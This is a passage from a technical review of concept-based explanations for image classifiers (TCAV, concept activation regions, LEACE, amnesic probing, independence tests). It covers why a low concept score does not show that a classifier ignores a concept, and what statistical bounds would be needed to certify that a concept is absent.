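| Check edited pairs for the known cases | 100 |

The double labelling comes first because it takes little work and may make the rest unnecessary. If the experts can't agree on a concept, they should redefine or drop it before anyone labels more images.

The team can also use the labels from the 200 checks to train the CAV, without affecting the corrected share. With the error rates from the example, the checks yield about 73 confirmed positives and 97 confirmed negatives, enough for the 60 of each that Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend. The team can't test the CAV on the same images, so the table lists the 100 test images separately.

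Those 100 images are the weakest part of the plan. If 24% of them show the concept, the test has only 24 positives. If a CAV's classifier recognises 18 of those, its detection rate could be anywhere from 55% to 88%. A team that needs a better estimate can have the expert label more of the images that the model marked, as long as it weights the results by how common such images are.

Concepts on which the model makes more errors should generally get more of the expert's checks. After about 40 checks, the team will have a rough estimate of the model's error rate for each concept. If the model is wrong on 20% of images for one concept and 2% for another, the first should get about three times as many of the remaining checks. This is because the best allocation is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, which is 0.40 for the first concept and 0.14 for the second. If the model makes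 very many errors on a concept, it may be cheaper to stop using its labels and have the expert label every image for that concept.

The number of concepts affects the budget more than any of these adjustments. With 24 concepts, the same 40 hours would leave 100 judgements for each, half of what this plan uses to check the proxy labels. It would be better to test only the few concepts that could change a decision about the classifier, such as rulers or dark corners.

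## Does a low score show that the classifier ignores a concept?

Suppose a team wants to know whether a melanoma classifier relies on rulers, which doctors sometimes place next to a mole to show its size. The TCAV scores for "ruler" average about 0.5, and the t-test finds no significant difference from 0.5. The team may be tempted to report that the classifier ignores rulers. (An average near 0 would instead suggest reliance on the absence of rulers.)

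A non-significant t-test doesn't show that the classifier ignores the concept. It means that the data are consistent with a true mean of 0.5, but they may also be consistent with 0.65. With 20 runs, an average score of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% interval for the mean is 0.41 to 0.69. If the true mean were 0.6, a test on 20 runs with the same standard deviation would be significant less than a third of the time.

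Two tests of the same network can therefore disagree. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, studied a network that estimates people's ages from brain scans, and asked whether its estimates depend on concepts such as reaction time. They compared its error on two groups with the same ages, one in which reaction time was related to age as usual and one in which it was not. The error differed by 0.01 years, which was not significant. A more sensitive test then found a connection that the first had missed. The estimates tracked reaction time even after accounting for age and seven other concepts (p < 0.001). This doesn't prove that the network uses reaction time, because some other feature of the brain could affect both.

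More runs narrow the interval, and a careful report would state the largest effect that the data can't rule out. But even a very narrow interval around a TCAV score of 0.5 doesn't show that the classifier ignores the concept, because a classifier can use a concept in several ways and still score 0.5.

### Effects that cancel out

Let c be +1 if a concept is present and −1 if it is absent. Let s be some other property of the input that is +1 or −1 equally often, whatever the value of c. Suppose the class score is c × s, and the classifier assigns an input to the class if the score is positive. The class then contains two kinds of input in equal numbers:

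| c | s | Class score | Derivative along c | Class score after changing c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Changing the concept moves every input out of the class, so the classifier depends on the concept about as much as it could. But the derivative along c equals s, which is positive for exactly half of the inputs, so the TCAV score is 0.5. Extra runs only bring the average closer to 0.5.

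Measuring the size of the effect doesn't help if positive and negative effects can still cancel. In this example, the average derivative, the average ICS score and the causal concept effect are all zero. Choosing another layer doesn't help either. If a later layer holds only the product c × s, a linear classifier can't recover c from it, and the CAV points in an arbitrary direction.

Something similar could happen in a real classifier if a ruler raised the melanoma score next to a dark mole and lowered it next to a pale one. An analyst who suspected this could calculate separate scores for dark and pale moles, which would be 1 and 0. An analyst with no such suspicion can average the absolute values of the derivatives, which gives 1 in the example. Absolute values don't average to zero even for a meaningless direction, so the analyst has to compare the result with those from random CAVs.

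### A slope of zero

TCAV also depends on how the class score changes right at the input. Suppose a layer has two activations, a for stripes and b for something else, and the score for "zebra" is

min(1, 2a) + b

For every zebra picture, a is 1. The first term has already reached its maximum, so a small step towards more stripes does not change the score. Removing the stripes (a = 0) would lower the score by 1.

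With a perfect CAV of (1, 0), every derivative is zero. TCAV counts only positive derivatives, so the score is 0, which a reader could mistake for evidence that stripes count against "zebra". In practice, the CAV will be slightly tilted, so the score will flip between 0 and 1 from run to run, as Schrouff and colleagues saw with irrelevant concepts. If both scores are equally common, the average is 0.5 and the test detects no effect.

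RCAV's longer step doesn't solve this problem, because it also moves towards more stripes. ICS can solve it, because it can subtract the concept direction from the activations. Subtracting one unit of (1, 0) lowers the score by 1, which is the correct answer.

### Concepts that no straight boundary separates

A CAV exists only if a flat boundary can separate the examples with the concept from those without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that training gives a network no reason to arrange its activations that way. It has to separate the classes, not the concepts. Their example has four classes, to which these coordinates add an illustration:

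| Class | Activations | Striped? |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | yes |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | no |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | no |

A straight line can cut off any one of the four corners, so the next layer can recognise every class. But no straight line separates tigers and zebras from lions and cows. The striped animals average (0, 0), and so do the others, so the CAV's direction depends on noise. Suppose the tiger score is the sum of the two activations, and removing a tiger's stripes moves it to the lion's corner. The tiger score then falls from 2 to 0, but TCAV scores for stripes would scatter around 0.5.

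Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the CAV with a concept activation region, which may consist of several separate clusters. They define the concept density at a point h in activation space as

ρ(h) = (average closeness of h to the positives) − (average closeness of h to the negatives)

The density is positive near tigers and zebras and negative near lions and cows. To save computation, they find the region with a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries. Their TCAR score is the share of a class's inputs whose activations lie inside the region.

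They tested this on networks that recognise handwritten digits, abnormal heartbeats and the birds in CUB, with 200 positives and 200 negatives per concept. Curved boundaries recognised concepts in new examples more accurately than straight ones, especially in the deeper layers. They then compared both scores with the share of each class that people had labelled as having the concept. These are the correlations:

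| Dataset | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAV missed the curves in the digit 2, for example, and linked American crows with yellow wings.

This comparison shows that the regions are good concept detectors, but it doesn't show that TCAR identifies the concepts the classifier uses. TCAR doesn't use the layers after the chosen one, so if the region is accurate, TCAR will match the labels whatever the classifier does with the concept. In the earlier network, whose class score doesn't depend on its stripe activation, TCAR for "zebra" would be 1. A TCAR of 0 isn't evidence that the concept is irrelevant either, because the class may depend on the concept's absence.

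Concept activation regions are more useful for checking why a TCAV score is low. If a curved boundary separates new examples with the concept from those without it, and a straight boundary doesn't, the CAV has failed to capture the concept and its score is not evidence about the classifier.

### The wrong layer or the wrong examples

A CAV can also fail because the chosen layer doesn't represent the concept well. Analysts usually pick one of the deeper layers, but *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that the best choice depends on the concept and the network, and that shallower layers may represent some concepts better. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's bird network, however, some concept classifiers were no better than chance at two of the earlier layers. Since scores can also differ between layers that do represent the concept,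 a null result from one layer is weak evidence about the whole network.

Wrong labels in the probe set also make the CAV less reliable, since even random errors shrink the distance between the two averages. If 30% of the positives lack the concept and 39% of the negatives have it, the distance falls to 1 − 0.30 − 0.39 = 31% of its true length, and it would take about ten times as many examples (1/0.31²) to get a CAV as reliable as one built from correct labels.

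A noisy CAV pulls the TCAV score towards 0.5. In the earlier example with 30 negatives, an input with a true derivative of 0.1 had a positive estimated derivative only 71% of the time. If every input in the class were like that, the average score would be 0.71 instead of 1. Averaging over more runs would estimate the 0.71 more precisely but wouldn't bring it closer to 1, which is why *α-TCAV* calls such averages underconfident.

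If the errors are systematic, the CAV may represent something other than the concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) collected pictures that CAV classifiers had wrongly accepted as examples of a concept. Sky seemed to matter to the classifier for "building", and roads and buildings seemed to matter to the one for "car". If a network recognises buildings by their windows and ignores the sky, a CAV that mostly represents sky could get a score near 0.5 for "building".

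Before interpreting a low score, the analyst should check the CAV's accuracy on new examples, including buildings without sky and sky without buildings. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) shows that scores can also be manipulated, so a low score from someone with an interest in the result needs an independent check.

### Planted signals that TCAV found and missed

The best way to find out how often TCAV misses a concept is to run it on networks known to use one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with three tasks:

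- **Bone age:** sorting X-rays of hands into five age groups, from infancy to after puberty.
- **Knee:** grading osteoarthritis in X-rays from 0 to 4.
- **Dog breeds:** telling ten breeds apart in photographs.

They planted a spurious signal in the training pictures of one class, such as the pre-puberty group. The signal was a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They trained a small network and a ResNet-50, with five versions of each kind of model.

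To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they took pictures without it that the network had not assigned to the target class, and added the signal:

spurious score = (pictures that move to the target class) / (all pictures tested)

If adding the tag changes the prediction to "pre-puberty" for 176 of 200 pictures, the score is 0.88. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 for a planted signal, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

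This is good ground truth because it comes from the networks' behaviour, not just from the training data. But the cut-offs leave out the networks in between, so the experiment can't show how well TCAV works on a network that relies on the tag only some of the time. A normal network may also respond to the tag a little. The tag could change its answer in 9% of pictures, or change the class scores in all of them without changing the answer.

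Three measures compare the explanations of spurious and normal networks:

| Measure | Explanation of | Compared with | High similarity means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection | A spurious network, on pictures with the signal | An ideal explanation that names only the signal | The method finds a signal it tests for |
| Cause for concern | A spurious network, on pictures without the signal | A normal network, on pictures without the signal | The method gives no warning |
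| False alarm | A normal network, on pictures with the signal | A spurious network, on pictures with the signal | The method may blame a network that ignores the signal |

The TCAV analysis used 100 linear classifiers per concept. For the bone-age concepts, a radiologist marked six regions that doctors inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints. Two sets of scores were compared with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks for any difference between two distributions.

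When the concepts tested included the signal, TCAV found the tag and the stripes but not the blur. The description of this test is confusing because Adebayo and colleagues treat a significant difference from the ideal explanation as a success, when it should count as a failure. They probably compared the signal's scores with something other than the ideal explanation. Even so, the blur is the clearest case here of TCAV missing a concept that the classifier uses. Adding blur moved more than 85% of the pictures to the target class, and the tester had the right concept and as many correctly labelled examples as needed.

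TCAV also raised few false alarms. The tests didn't indicate that the normal networks relied on the planted signals. Saliency maps did worse. The bone-age maps of normal networks had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 (where 1 means identical) to a map that marked only the tag. TCAV's result doesn't prove that false alarms are rare, because it comes from tests that failed to find a difference. TCAV also gave significant scores to an unused colour on BARS.

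### A later test on skin lesions

Rane and colleagues ran the closest thing to a replication. They inserted the round outline of a microscope lens into melanoma pictures and trained ten networks, with the lens in 0% to 90% of the melanomas. The networks relied on the lens much less than in the earlier study. The lens accounted for 0.2 to 7 percentage points of accuracy in the nine networks whose training pictures included it.

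Weak reliance is harder to detect, and TCAV did not detect it reliably. Rane and colleagues found only subtle and inconsistent differences between its scores for the clean network and for the one trained with the lens in 40% of the melanomas. TCAV also assigned importance to a timestamp that no network had seen in training. The timestamp's share of the total importance ranged from 0.5% to 11%, depending on how often it appeared together with the lens in the test pictures. An equal split among the 18 concepts and classes would have given it 5.6%.

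This doesn't necessarily contradict the few false alarms in the earlier study, because the two studies measured different things. Rane and colleagues didn't test whether a score was significant, but rescaled it so that 0.5 became 0 and both 0 and 1 became 1. Their main comparison also used the last two layers, where little more than a linear step follows and a single CAV tends to score exactly 0 or 1. After rescaling, both count as the greatest possible importance. The ground truth is also less certain. A network that never saw a timestamp had no reason to learn it, but it might still respond to one, and a spurious score would have shown whether it did.

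Their own method, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains once the others are taken into account. It attributed less than 1% of the variation to the timestamp, and the share it attributed to the lens rose from about 0% to 43% across the ten networks. However, ICON can also miss a concept the classifier uses, because it credits variation that two concepts share to the stronger one. If the output is 0.6 × A + 0.4 × B, and A and B have a correlation of 0.9, A gets 97% of the credit and B only 3%, even though changing B has two thirds of the effect of changing A. ICON is therefore good at avoiding false alarms, but a low ICON score is a poor basis for claiming that a concept doesn't matter.

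### Signals that nobody put on the list

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of. Adebayo and colleagues used their cause-for-concern measure to check whether a network's scores for clinical concepts would change if it relied on a spurious signal instead. They found no significant difference between the clinical scores of spurious and normal networks for any of the three signals. An analyst who had tested the wrist and the finger joints, but not the tag, would have had no reason to suspect a network that relied on the tag.

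That is also a failure to reject a null hypothesis, and the test may have been weak. If it compared only six clinical scores with six others, it could be significant only if the two sets hardly overlapped. The conclusion is still plausible, because a network that learns to read a tag may keep using the wrist when there is no tag. A correct explanation would then give the wrist the same score as before.

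One possible solution is to let a program propose the concepts. Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE) cuts pictures into segments and groups similar ones, so in principle it could find a tag that nobody listed. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures and didn't work for the stripes or the blur. Tags from a quarter of the pictures might be enough to form a group, but a program can't cut out a blurred background because it isn't a separate object.

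ICON reports how much of the variation none of the listed concepts explains. A large unexplained share might mean that a shortcut is missing from the list, but the share also includes legitimate features that nobody listed and concepts that the network doesn't encode linearly, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge. In the skin-lesion networks, the unexplained share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer, both in the clean network and in one that relied on the lens.

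A small unexplained share can also mislead. ICON's list includes the correct class so that a concept doesn't get credit merely for correlating with it. If every pre-puberty X-ray in the test set had a tag and no other X-ray did, "tag" and "pre-puberty" would be the same variable. Variation due to an unlisted tag would then be attributed to the class, and the unexplained share would stay small even if the network relied on the tag.

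### What people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people reject a faulty network. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one group that the classifier might rely on spurious signals and didn't tell the other. These are the median ratings:

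| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (a saliency map) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants rejected the spurious network (median of 2) only when they saw TCAV scores and had been warned about possible spurious signals.

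TCAV did better than the other explanations in this study, but the warning may have mattered less than the headline suggests. With TCAV, the median rating for the spurious network was one point below that for the normal one, with or without the warning. The warning lowered both medians by a point, which put the spurious network below the middle of the scale. It seems to have made participants more suspicious in general rather than better at telling the two networks apart. However, medians on a five-point scale are coarse and could hide a difference.

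### Reliance on absence after a correction

A classifier can also use a concept even when a test on the obvious class finds little effect. *What is Missing?* describes such a case with pictures of skin lesions. In the training data, every benign lesion had a colourful patch next to it and no malignant lesion did, so the network learnt to associate the patch with benign lesions.

The researchers then trained a second network with a penalty for letting the patch influence the benign score. The share of the benign explanation that fell on the patch dropped from 40% to 8%, so the correction seemed to have worked. But the network could still treat the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. A third network also had a penalty on the malignant score. The table shows how many malignant lesions each network classified correctly:

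| Network | Without patches | With patches |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 99% | 0% |
| Penalty on the benign score | 88% | 17% |
| Penalty on both scores | 88% | 43% |

Adding patches still cut the third network's accuracy on malignant lesions by more than half, so the network was still using the patches unless they hid part of the lesions. The study describes this network as largely corrected because its average accuracy on pictures without patches was 81%, the same as that of a network trained on unbiased data, but accuracy on those pictures doesn't measure how a network responds to a patch.

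TCAV could find this kind of reliance because it can test how "patch" affects the malignant score even though no malignant training picture contains a patch. The analyst would have to run TCAV for both classes and treat a TCAV score near 0 for "malignant" as a warning.

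## What would it take to certify that a concept is absent?

A hospital that plans to use a melanoma classifier may ask for a certificate of absence for rulers, which gives a bound on how much the classifier uses them, along with the bound's assumptions and confidence level. "The classifier doesn't use rulers" can mean at least three different things, so someone first has to decide which meaning to certify.

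| Claim | What it means | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable | Nobody can tell from a layer's activations whether the picture contains a ruler | Every possible readout fails |
| No effect | Adding or removing a ruler never changes the output | An argument from the network's own calculations that covers every input |
| Small effect | On a stated population, adding or removing a ruler changes the output less often, or by less, than a chosen margin | Enough counterfactual pairs from that population |

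One working readout is enough to refute the claim that a concept is unreadable, as is one pair of pictures that shows an effect for the claim that it has none. A limited number of pictures can support the claim that the effect is small, because that claim allows for exceptions.

### Activations that hide a concept

*LEACE* (2023) gives a precise condition under which a concept can't be read from a layer by a linear readout, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Pictures with and without a ruler have the same average activations if and only if no linear readout predicts rulers better than a constant guess does.

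The theorem measures error with a convex loss, the kind that most linear classifiers minimise in training. With such a loss, a readout's average error is at least as large as it would be if every picture had the average activations of its group. If the two groups have the same average activations, the readout would give all of those averaged pictures the same answer, so it can't beat a constant guess.

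The paper uses this result to erase concepts. Its method rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the part correlated with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. Suppose a layer's first activation is c + n and its second is n, where c is +1 with a ruler and −1 without one, and n is background noise that is also +1 or −1. The method subtracts the second activation from the first to find c, then removes c from the first, leaving (n, n). Deleting the first activation would also make the average activations equal with and without a ruler, but the mean squared change to the activations would be 2 instead of 1.

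A concept can still be detectable when an activation has the same average with and without it. Suppose an activation is 0 for every picture without a ruler, and for pictures with a ruler it is 1 in three quarters of cases and −3 in the rest. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression would learn nothing from this activation. But predicting a ruler whenever the activation is above 0.5 would be right for 87.5% of pictures if the groups are the same size. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about ranking, that equal averages don't prevent a linear score from ranking pictures with the concept above those without it.

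A non-linear readout can separate groups that no straight boundary can. In the earlier example with tigers, zebras, lions and cows at the four corners of a square, striped and plain animals have the same average activations, so the erasure method would change nothing, even though a curved boundary separates the two groups perfectly. The network's next layer is usually non-linear too, so it could also tell them apart.

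The average activations with and without a concept can also be equal overall but differ within each class. If an activation is +1 for malignant moles with a ruler and benign moles without one, and −1 for the others, its average is 0 both with and without a ruler when the four groups are the same size. But anyone who knows the diagnosis can always tell from the activation whether a ruler is present. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasing a concept overall from erasing it within each class.

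Other erasure methods aim for full statistical independence between the activations and the concept, which would prevent any readout from recovering the concept. An auditor can't confirm independence by trying readouts, because an untried one might still work. Even for a single readout, 51 correct answers on 100 balanced pictures are compatible with a true accuracy of 41% to 61%. Wrong concept labels also make a readable concept look unreadable.

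### Readable without an effect, and the reverse

Proving that a concept is unreadable may also be unnecessary, since a network can encode a concept without using it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some were trained only on past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from these networks with 78% to 83% accuracy, about the same as from networks trained on equally many ordinary sentences.

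Much of this information came from word representations that the networks were given at the start. When a network began with random ones, accuracy for tense was only 60% to 63%. These experiments show that being able to read a concept from a network is poor evidence that the network uses it. They don't prove that tense had no effect, because nobody changed the tense of a sentence to see whether the answer changed.

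In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information about a property from the language model BERT to test whether that information affected its predictions. They trained a linear classifier to read the property from BERT's activations, deleted the direction the classifier had used, and repeated this until no new classifier did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words, which it had done with about 94% accuracy before the removal.

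| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities, such as people and places | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

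Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. Removing phrase boundaries did none, even though probes could detect them accurately. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with the damage from removing a property.

This table isn't enough to certify that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier part of the network may already have used them. The result also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in these tests. When the word was hidden, as it mostly was during BERT's training, removing information about the starts and ends of phrases had small effects, lowering accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. The method also removes only what linear classifiers can find, so the rest of the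 network might still use what they missed.

Conversely, a concept can be unreadable and still have an effect. In the earlier example with the class score c × s, changing c reverses every score, but the score is positive half the time whether or not the concept is present, so it carries no information about c. This is an exception to the assumption in *LEACE* that if a network uses a concept, its output must carry information about it. No test could read c from a layer that holds only c × s, so a certificate that covers only readability could be granted even when the network relies completely on the concept.

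### Tests that can find a dependence but not rule one out

*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) tests whether a classifier's output depends on a concept by running a betting game. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the class score and the concept are independent. In the simplest version, each round records the class score and the concept's strength for two pictures, then swaps the two concept values. If score and concept are independent, the swapped pairs look like the real ones on average, and no betting strategy can expect to profit.

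After each round,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × payoff)

where stake and payoff both lie between −1 and 1. With a stake of 0.5 and a payoff of 0.4, wealth grows by 20%, and 17 such rounds in a row would take it from 1 to above 20. If the two are independent, the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. When it does, the test rejects independence.

If wealth never reaches 20, the concept may be unrelated to the score, but the test may also have had too few pictures or an unsuitable payoff. Teneggi and Sulam found examples of both problems. They trained a network to count coloured digits in pictures where the number of red threes depended on the number of green fives but not on the number of blue twos. With 100 pictures, a version of the test that accounts for the other digits ranked blue twos as more important than green fives.

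In another experiment, the output's exact dependence on each concept was known. One version of the test, whose payoff could compare only certain averages, never detected a real dependence, however strong, and more data wouldn't have helped. A version with a more flexible payoff detected it. An auditor who ran only the first version would have gotten a misleading null result from 1,000 examples, even though the test was correctly designed.

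The test also measures dependence, which is slightly different from use. The earlier two-activation network doesn't use stripes, but if its two activations rise and fall together in the test pictures, then with enough pictures the test will reject independence. That result would be correct about the pictures, but not about what the network uses.

To deal with such correlations, Teneggi and Sulam also test for dependence with the other listed concepts held fixed. The score for "dog" may go up when there is a stick in the picture, but perhaps not when tails and paws are held fixed. For this test, they have to generate plausible values of one concept given all the others. They estimate these values from data, so the limit on false alarms is only as reliable as the estimates.

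### A mathematical limit on such tests

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Let X be whether a picture contains a ruler, Y the class score, and Z everything else the auditor wants to account for, such as the size and colour of the mole. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, it will also detect a real dependence at most 5% of the time, however strong the dependence and however large the sample. It therefore does no better than a test that ignores the pictures and reports a dependence at random 5% of the time.

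The reason is roughly that a continuous measurement can hide information in its digits. In principle, the size of a mole to a hundred decimal places could encode both whether there is a ruler and what the score is. The ruler and the score would then be independent given the exact size, but they would look dependent in any realistic sample. A test that never reports dependence in such cases can't detect real dependence either.

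The theorem has two conditions that matter here:

- **Z is continuous.** If Z has only a few values, such as three skin tones, the auditor can test for dependence separately within each group.
- **The auditor assumes nothing else about how X, Y and Z are related.** If the auditor knows how likely a ruler is for each value of Z, a useful test is possible.

Tests that work in practice therefore rely on assumptions. Shah and Peters's test predicts X from Z and Y from Z, then checks whether the two prediction errors are correlated. It controls false alarms if both predictions are accurate enough. But it can miss a dependence whose direction varies. With the score c × s, it would miss the dependence even if Z included s, because the positive and negative correlations cancel.

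The theorem doesn't apply when the auditor edits the pictures. If the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to add a ruler to each picture, the chance of a ruler is known to be exactly 50%, whatever the mole looks like. Counterfactual pairs also let the auditor compare the same picture with and without the ruler. These experiments still can't prove that the ruler has no effect at all, because adding it to the next picture may change the output.

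### Guarantees relative to a vocabulary

Experiments can't prove that a concept is absent, but formal methods might seem able to. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for two kinds of concept sets. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that preserves the prediction when the method erases every other concept in a vocabulary. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. A set is minimal if no smaller part of it would have the same effect.

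By these definitions, a complete list of contrastive explanations for a picture would certify which concepts are absent for that picture. If none of them included "ruler", erasing it would never matter, alone or with other concepts. But a vocabulary of 300 concepts has 2³⁰⁰ subsets. The paper's exhaustive search stopped at pairs of concepts, and its other searches had limits of 250 steps or ten hours. A concept missing from the results may therefore belong to a set that the search didn't reach.

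The searches also assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original one. Canizales and colleagues tested this by adding random concepts to abductive explanations, and the assumption held in 53% to 99% of checks, depending on the network and the class. They prove that the definition of a contrastive explanation doesn't need the assumption, but without it one of their search procedures can miss a smaller set of concepts that changes the prediction. The procedure shrinks a set by trying to remove one concept at a time. If erasing A, B and C together changes the prediction, erasing any two of them doesn't, and erasing A alone does, the procedure will keep all three and miss that erasing A is enough.

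Any guarantee also depends on how the method represents and erases concepts. The vocabularies had 150 to 300 concepts, whose directions came from CLIP's text encoder. For cars that one network classified correctly, the same search found an average of 56, 167 or 1,602 contrastive explanations per picture, depending on which of three erasure methods it used. One of the most common explanations for CLIP recognising fields of annual crops consisted only of "fairy". CLIP may associate the two, or the direction called "fairy" may represent something else. A certificate that "ruler" is absent would have the same weakness, because the direction called "ruler" might not represent rulers.

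### An effect too small to matter

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that the concept has no effect on the classifier, and the result is "not significant" unless there is strong evidence against that assumption. In an equivalence test, the auditor instead chooses the largest acceptable effect in advance and assumes that the true effect is at least that large until the data show otherwise. A study that is too small or noisy to rule out an effect that large therefore can't be used to certify that the concept is absent.

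Suppose the margin is an average change of 0.01 in the probability of melanoma, in either direction. The auditor finds an average change of 0.003 over 200 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The 90% interval, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at 5%, is −0.003 to 0.009, so the effect is within the margin. With 50 pairs and the same average, the interval would be about −0.009 to 0.015. Neither result differs significantly from zero, but only the first supports a claim of absence.

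An average can still hide effects that cancel out. It is safer to bound how often the output changes, counting every pair in which the diagnosis changes or the probability moves by more than some amount. If the true rate of change is r, the chance of seeing no change in n independent pairs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 unchanged pairs, the bound is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 unchanged pairs. If one of the 300 pairs does change, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and returning it to 1% would take about 470 pairs in total, with only that one change.

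Teneggi and Sulam's game also requires 299 unchanged pairs if one bets against the opposite hypothesis, that at least 1% of outputs change. A bettor who stakes everything on no change can multiply their wealth by 1/0.99 for each unchanged pair, but loses it all at the first change. This bet is fair if the true rate is exactly 1%. Wealth first passes 20 at the 299th unchanged pair. The game can therefore support a claim that a concept is absent, provided the claim allows a margin, such as a change rate below 1%.

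These bounds assume that every edit worked. If only 80% of the edits changed the concept, and whether an edit worked was unrelated to how the classifier would respond, then only 80% of the classifier's changes could have shown up, and the bound rises from 1% to 1% / 0.8 = 1.25%. If the 80% was estimated from 100 checked pairs, allowing for the uncertainty in both numbers raises the bound to about 1.7%.

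A better method is to have someone check every pair without knowing the classifier's output and discard the failed edits. If 240 of the 300 pairs are good, the bound is again about 1.2%, and it no longer assumes that failed edits are typical, which could easily be wrong. An editing program may fail most often on rulers that cover much of the picture, and those rulers might also affect the classifier most.

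An auditor who tests 50 concepts has 50 chances to be wrong. To be 95% confident in all the bounds together, the auditor can calculate each one at a level of 0.05/50 = 0.001 instead of 0.05.

| Unchanged pairs per concept | Concepts certified together | Successful edits | Upper bound on the rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 100% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 1 | 80% | 1.25% |
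| 300 | 50 | 100% | 2.3% |
| 300 | 50 | 80% | 2.8% |
| 690 | 50 | 100% | 1.0% |

The last row requires 34,500 pairs in total, which would take 575 hours to check at one pair a minute. A layperson can check for rulers, but most medical concepts require dermatologists, who could not check nearly that many pairs.

The pairs also have to be independent and come from the right population. If the 300 pairs show 100 patients, the cautious approach is to count patients, so observing no change in any of them bounds the share of patients affected at about 3%. Subgroups are harder to certify. If 30 of 300 patients have dark skin, their results alone give a bound of 9.5%, so a 1% bound for all patients does not rule out frequent errors in that group.

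The acceptable margin depends on how people will use the classifier. The 10% cut-off that Adebayo and colleagues used for normal networks was enough to separate two kinds of network in an experiment. But in a screening programme with a million pictures a year, even a 1% margin could mean 10,000 diagnoses a year that depend on a ruler.

### The concept that nobody listed

None of these bounds covers a concept that nobody tested. An auditor might hope to show instead that the listed concepts explain everything the classifier does, which would leave no room for others. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a completeness score for this kind of question. It measures how much of the classifier's accuracy one can recover from the concept scores alone:

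completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the classifier − accuracy of guessing)

If the classifier is 90% accurate, predictions from the listed concepts alone are 88% accurate, and guessing is 50% accurate, completeness is 0.38/0.40 = 0.95. More than 5% of the classifier's behaviour could still depend on unlisted concepts, because a listed concept can be correlated with an unlisted one that the classifier uses.

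Suppose a classifier relies entirely on a hospital tag that is missing from the concept list. Half the pictures have the tag, and it always matches the correct diagnosis, so the classifier is right every time. "Irregular border" is on the list and is present in 98% of the tagged pictures and 2% of the others. Knowing only the border is therefore enough to reproduce 98% of the classifier's answers. Completeness is (0.98 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.96, although borders have no effect on the classifier.

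The score also depends on how the analyst gets an answer from the concepts. The completeness measure behind ConceptShap trains a small network to do this. Kumar and Ahuja's check with random directions suggests that a high score may reflect that network's flexibility rather than the choice of concepts.

Low completeness is more informative, since it suggests that the list is missing something that matters, but it doesn't show whether the missing concept is a spurious signal or a legitimate sign of disease. High completeness can't bound the effect of unlisted concepts unless the auditor also breaks the correlations that let one concept stand in for another. In the example, pictures from a hospital that doesn't use tags would expose the problem.

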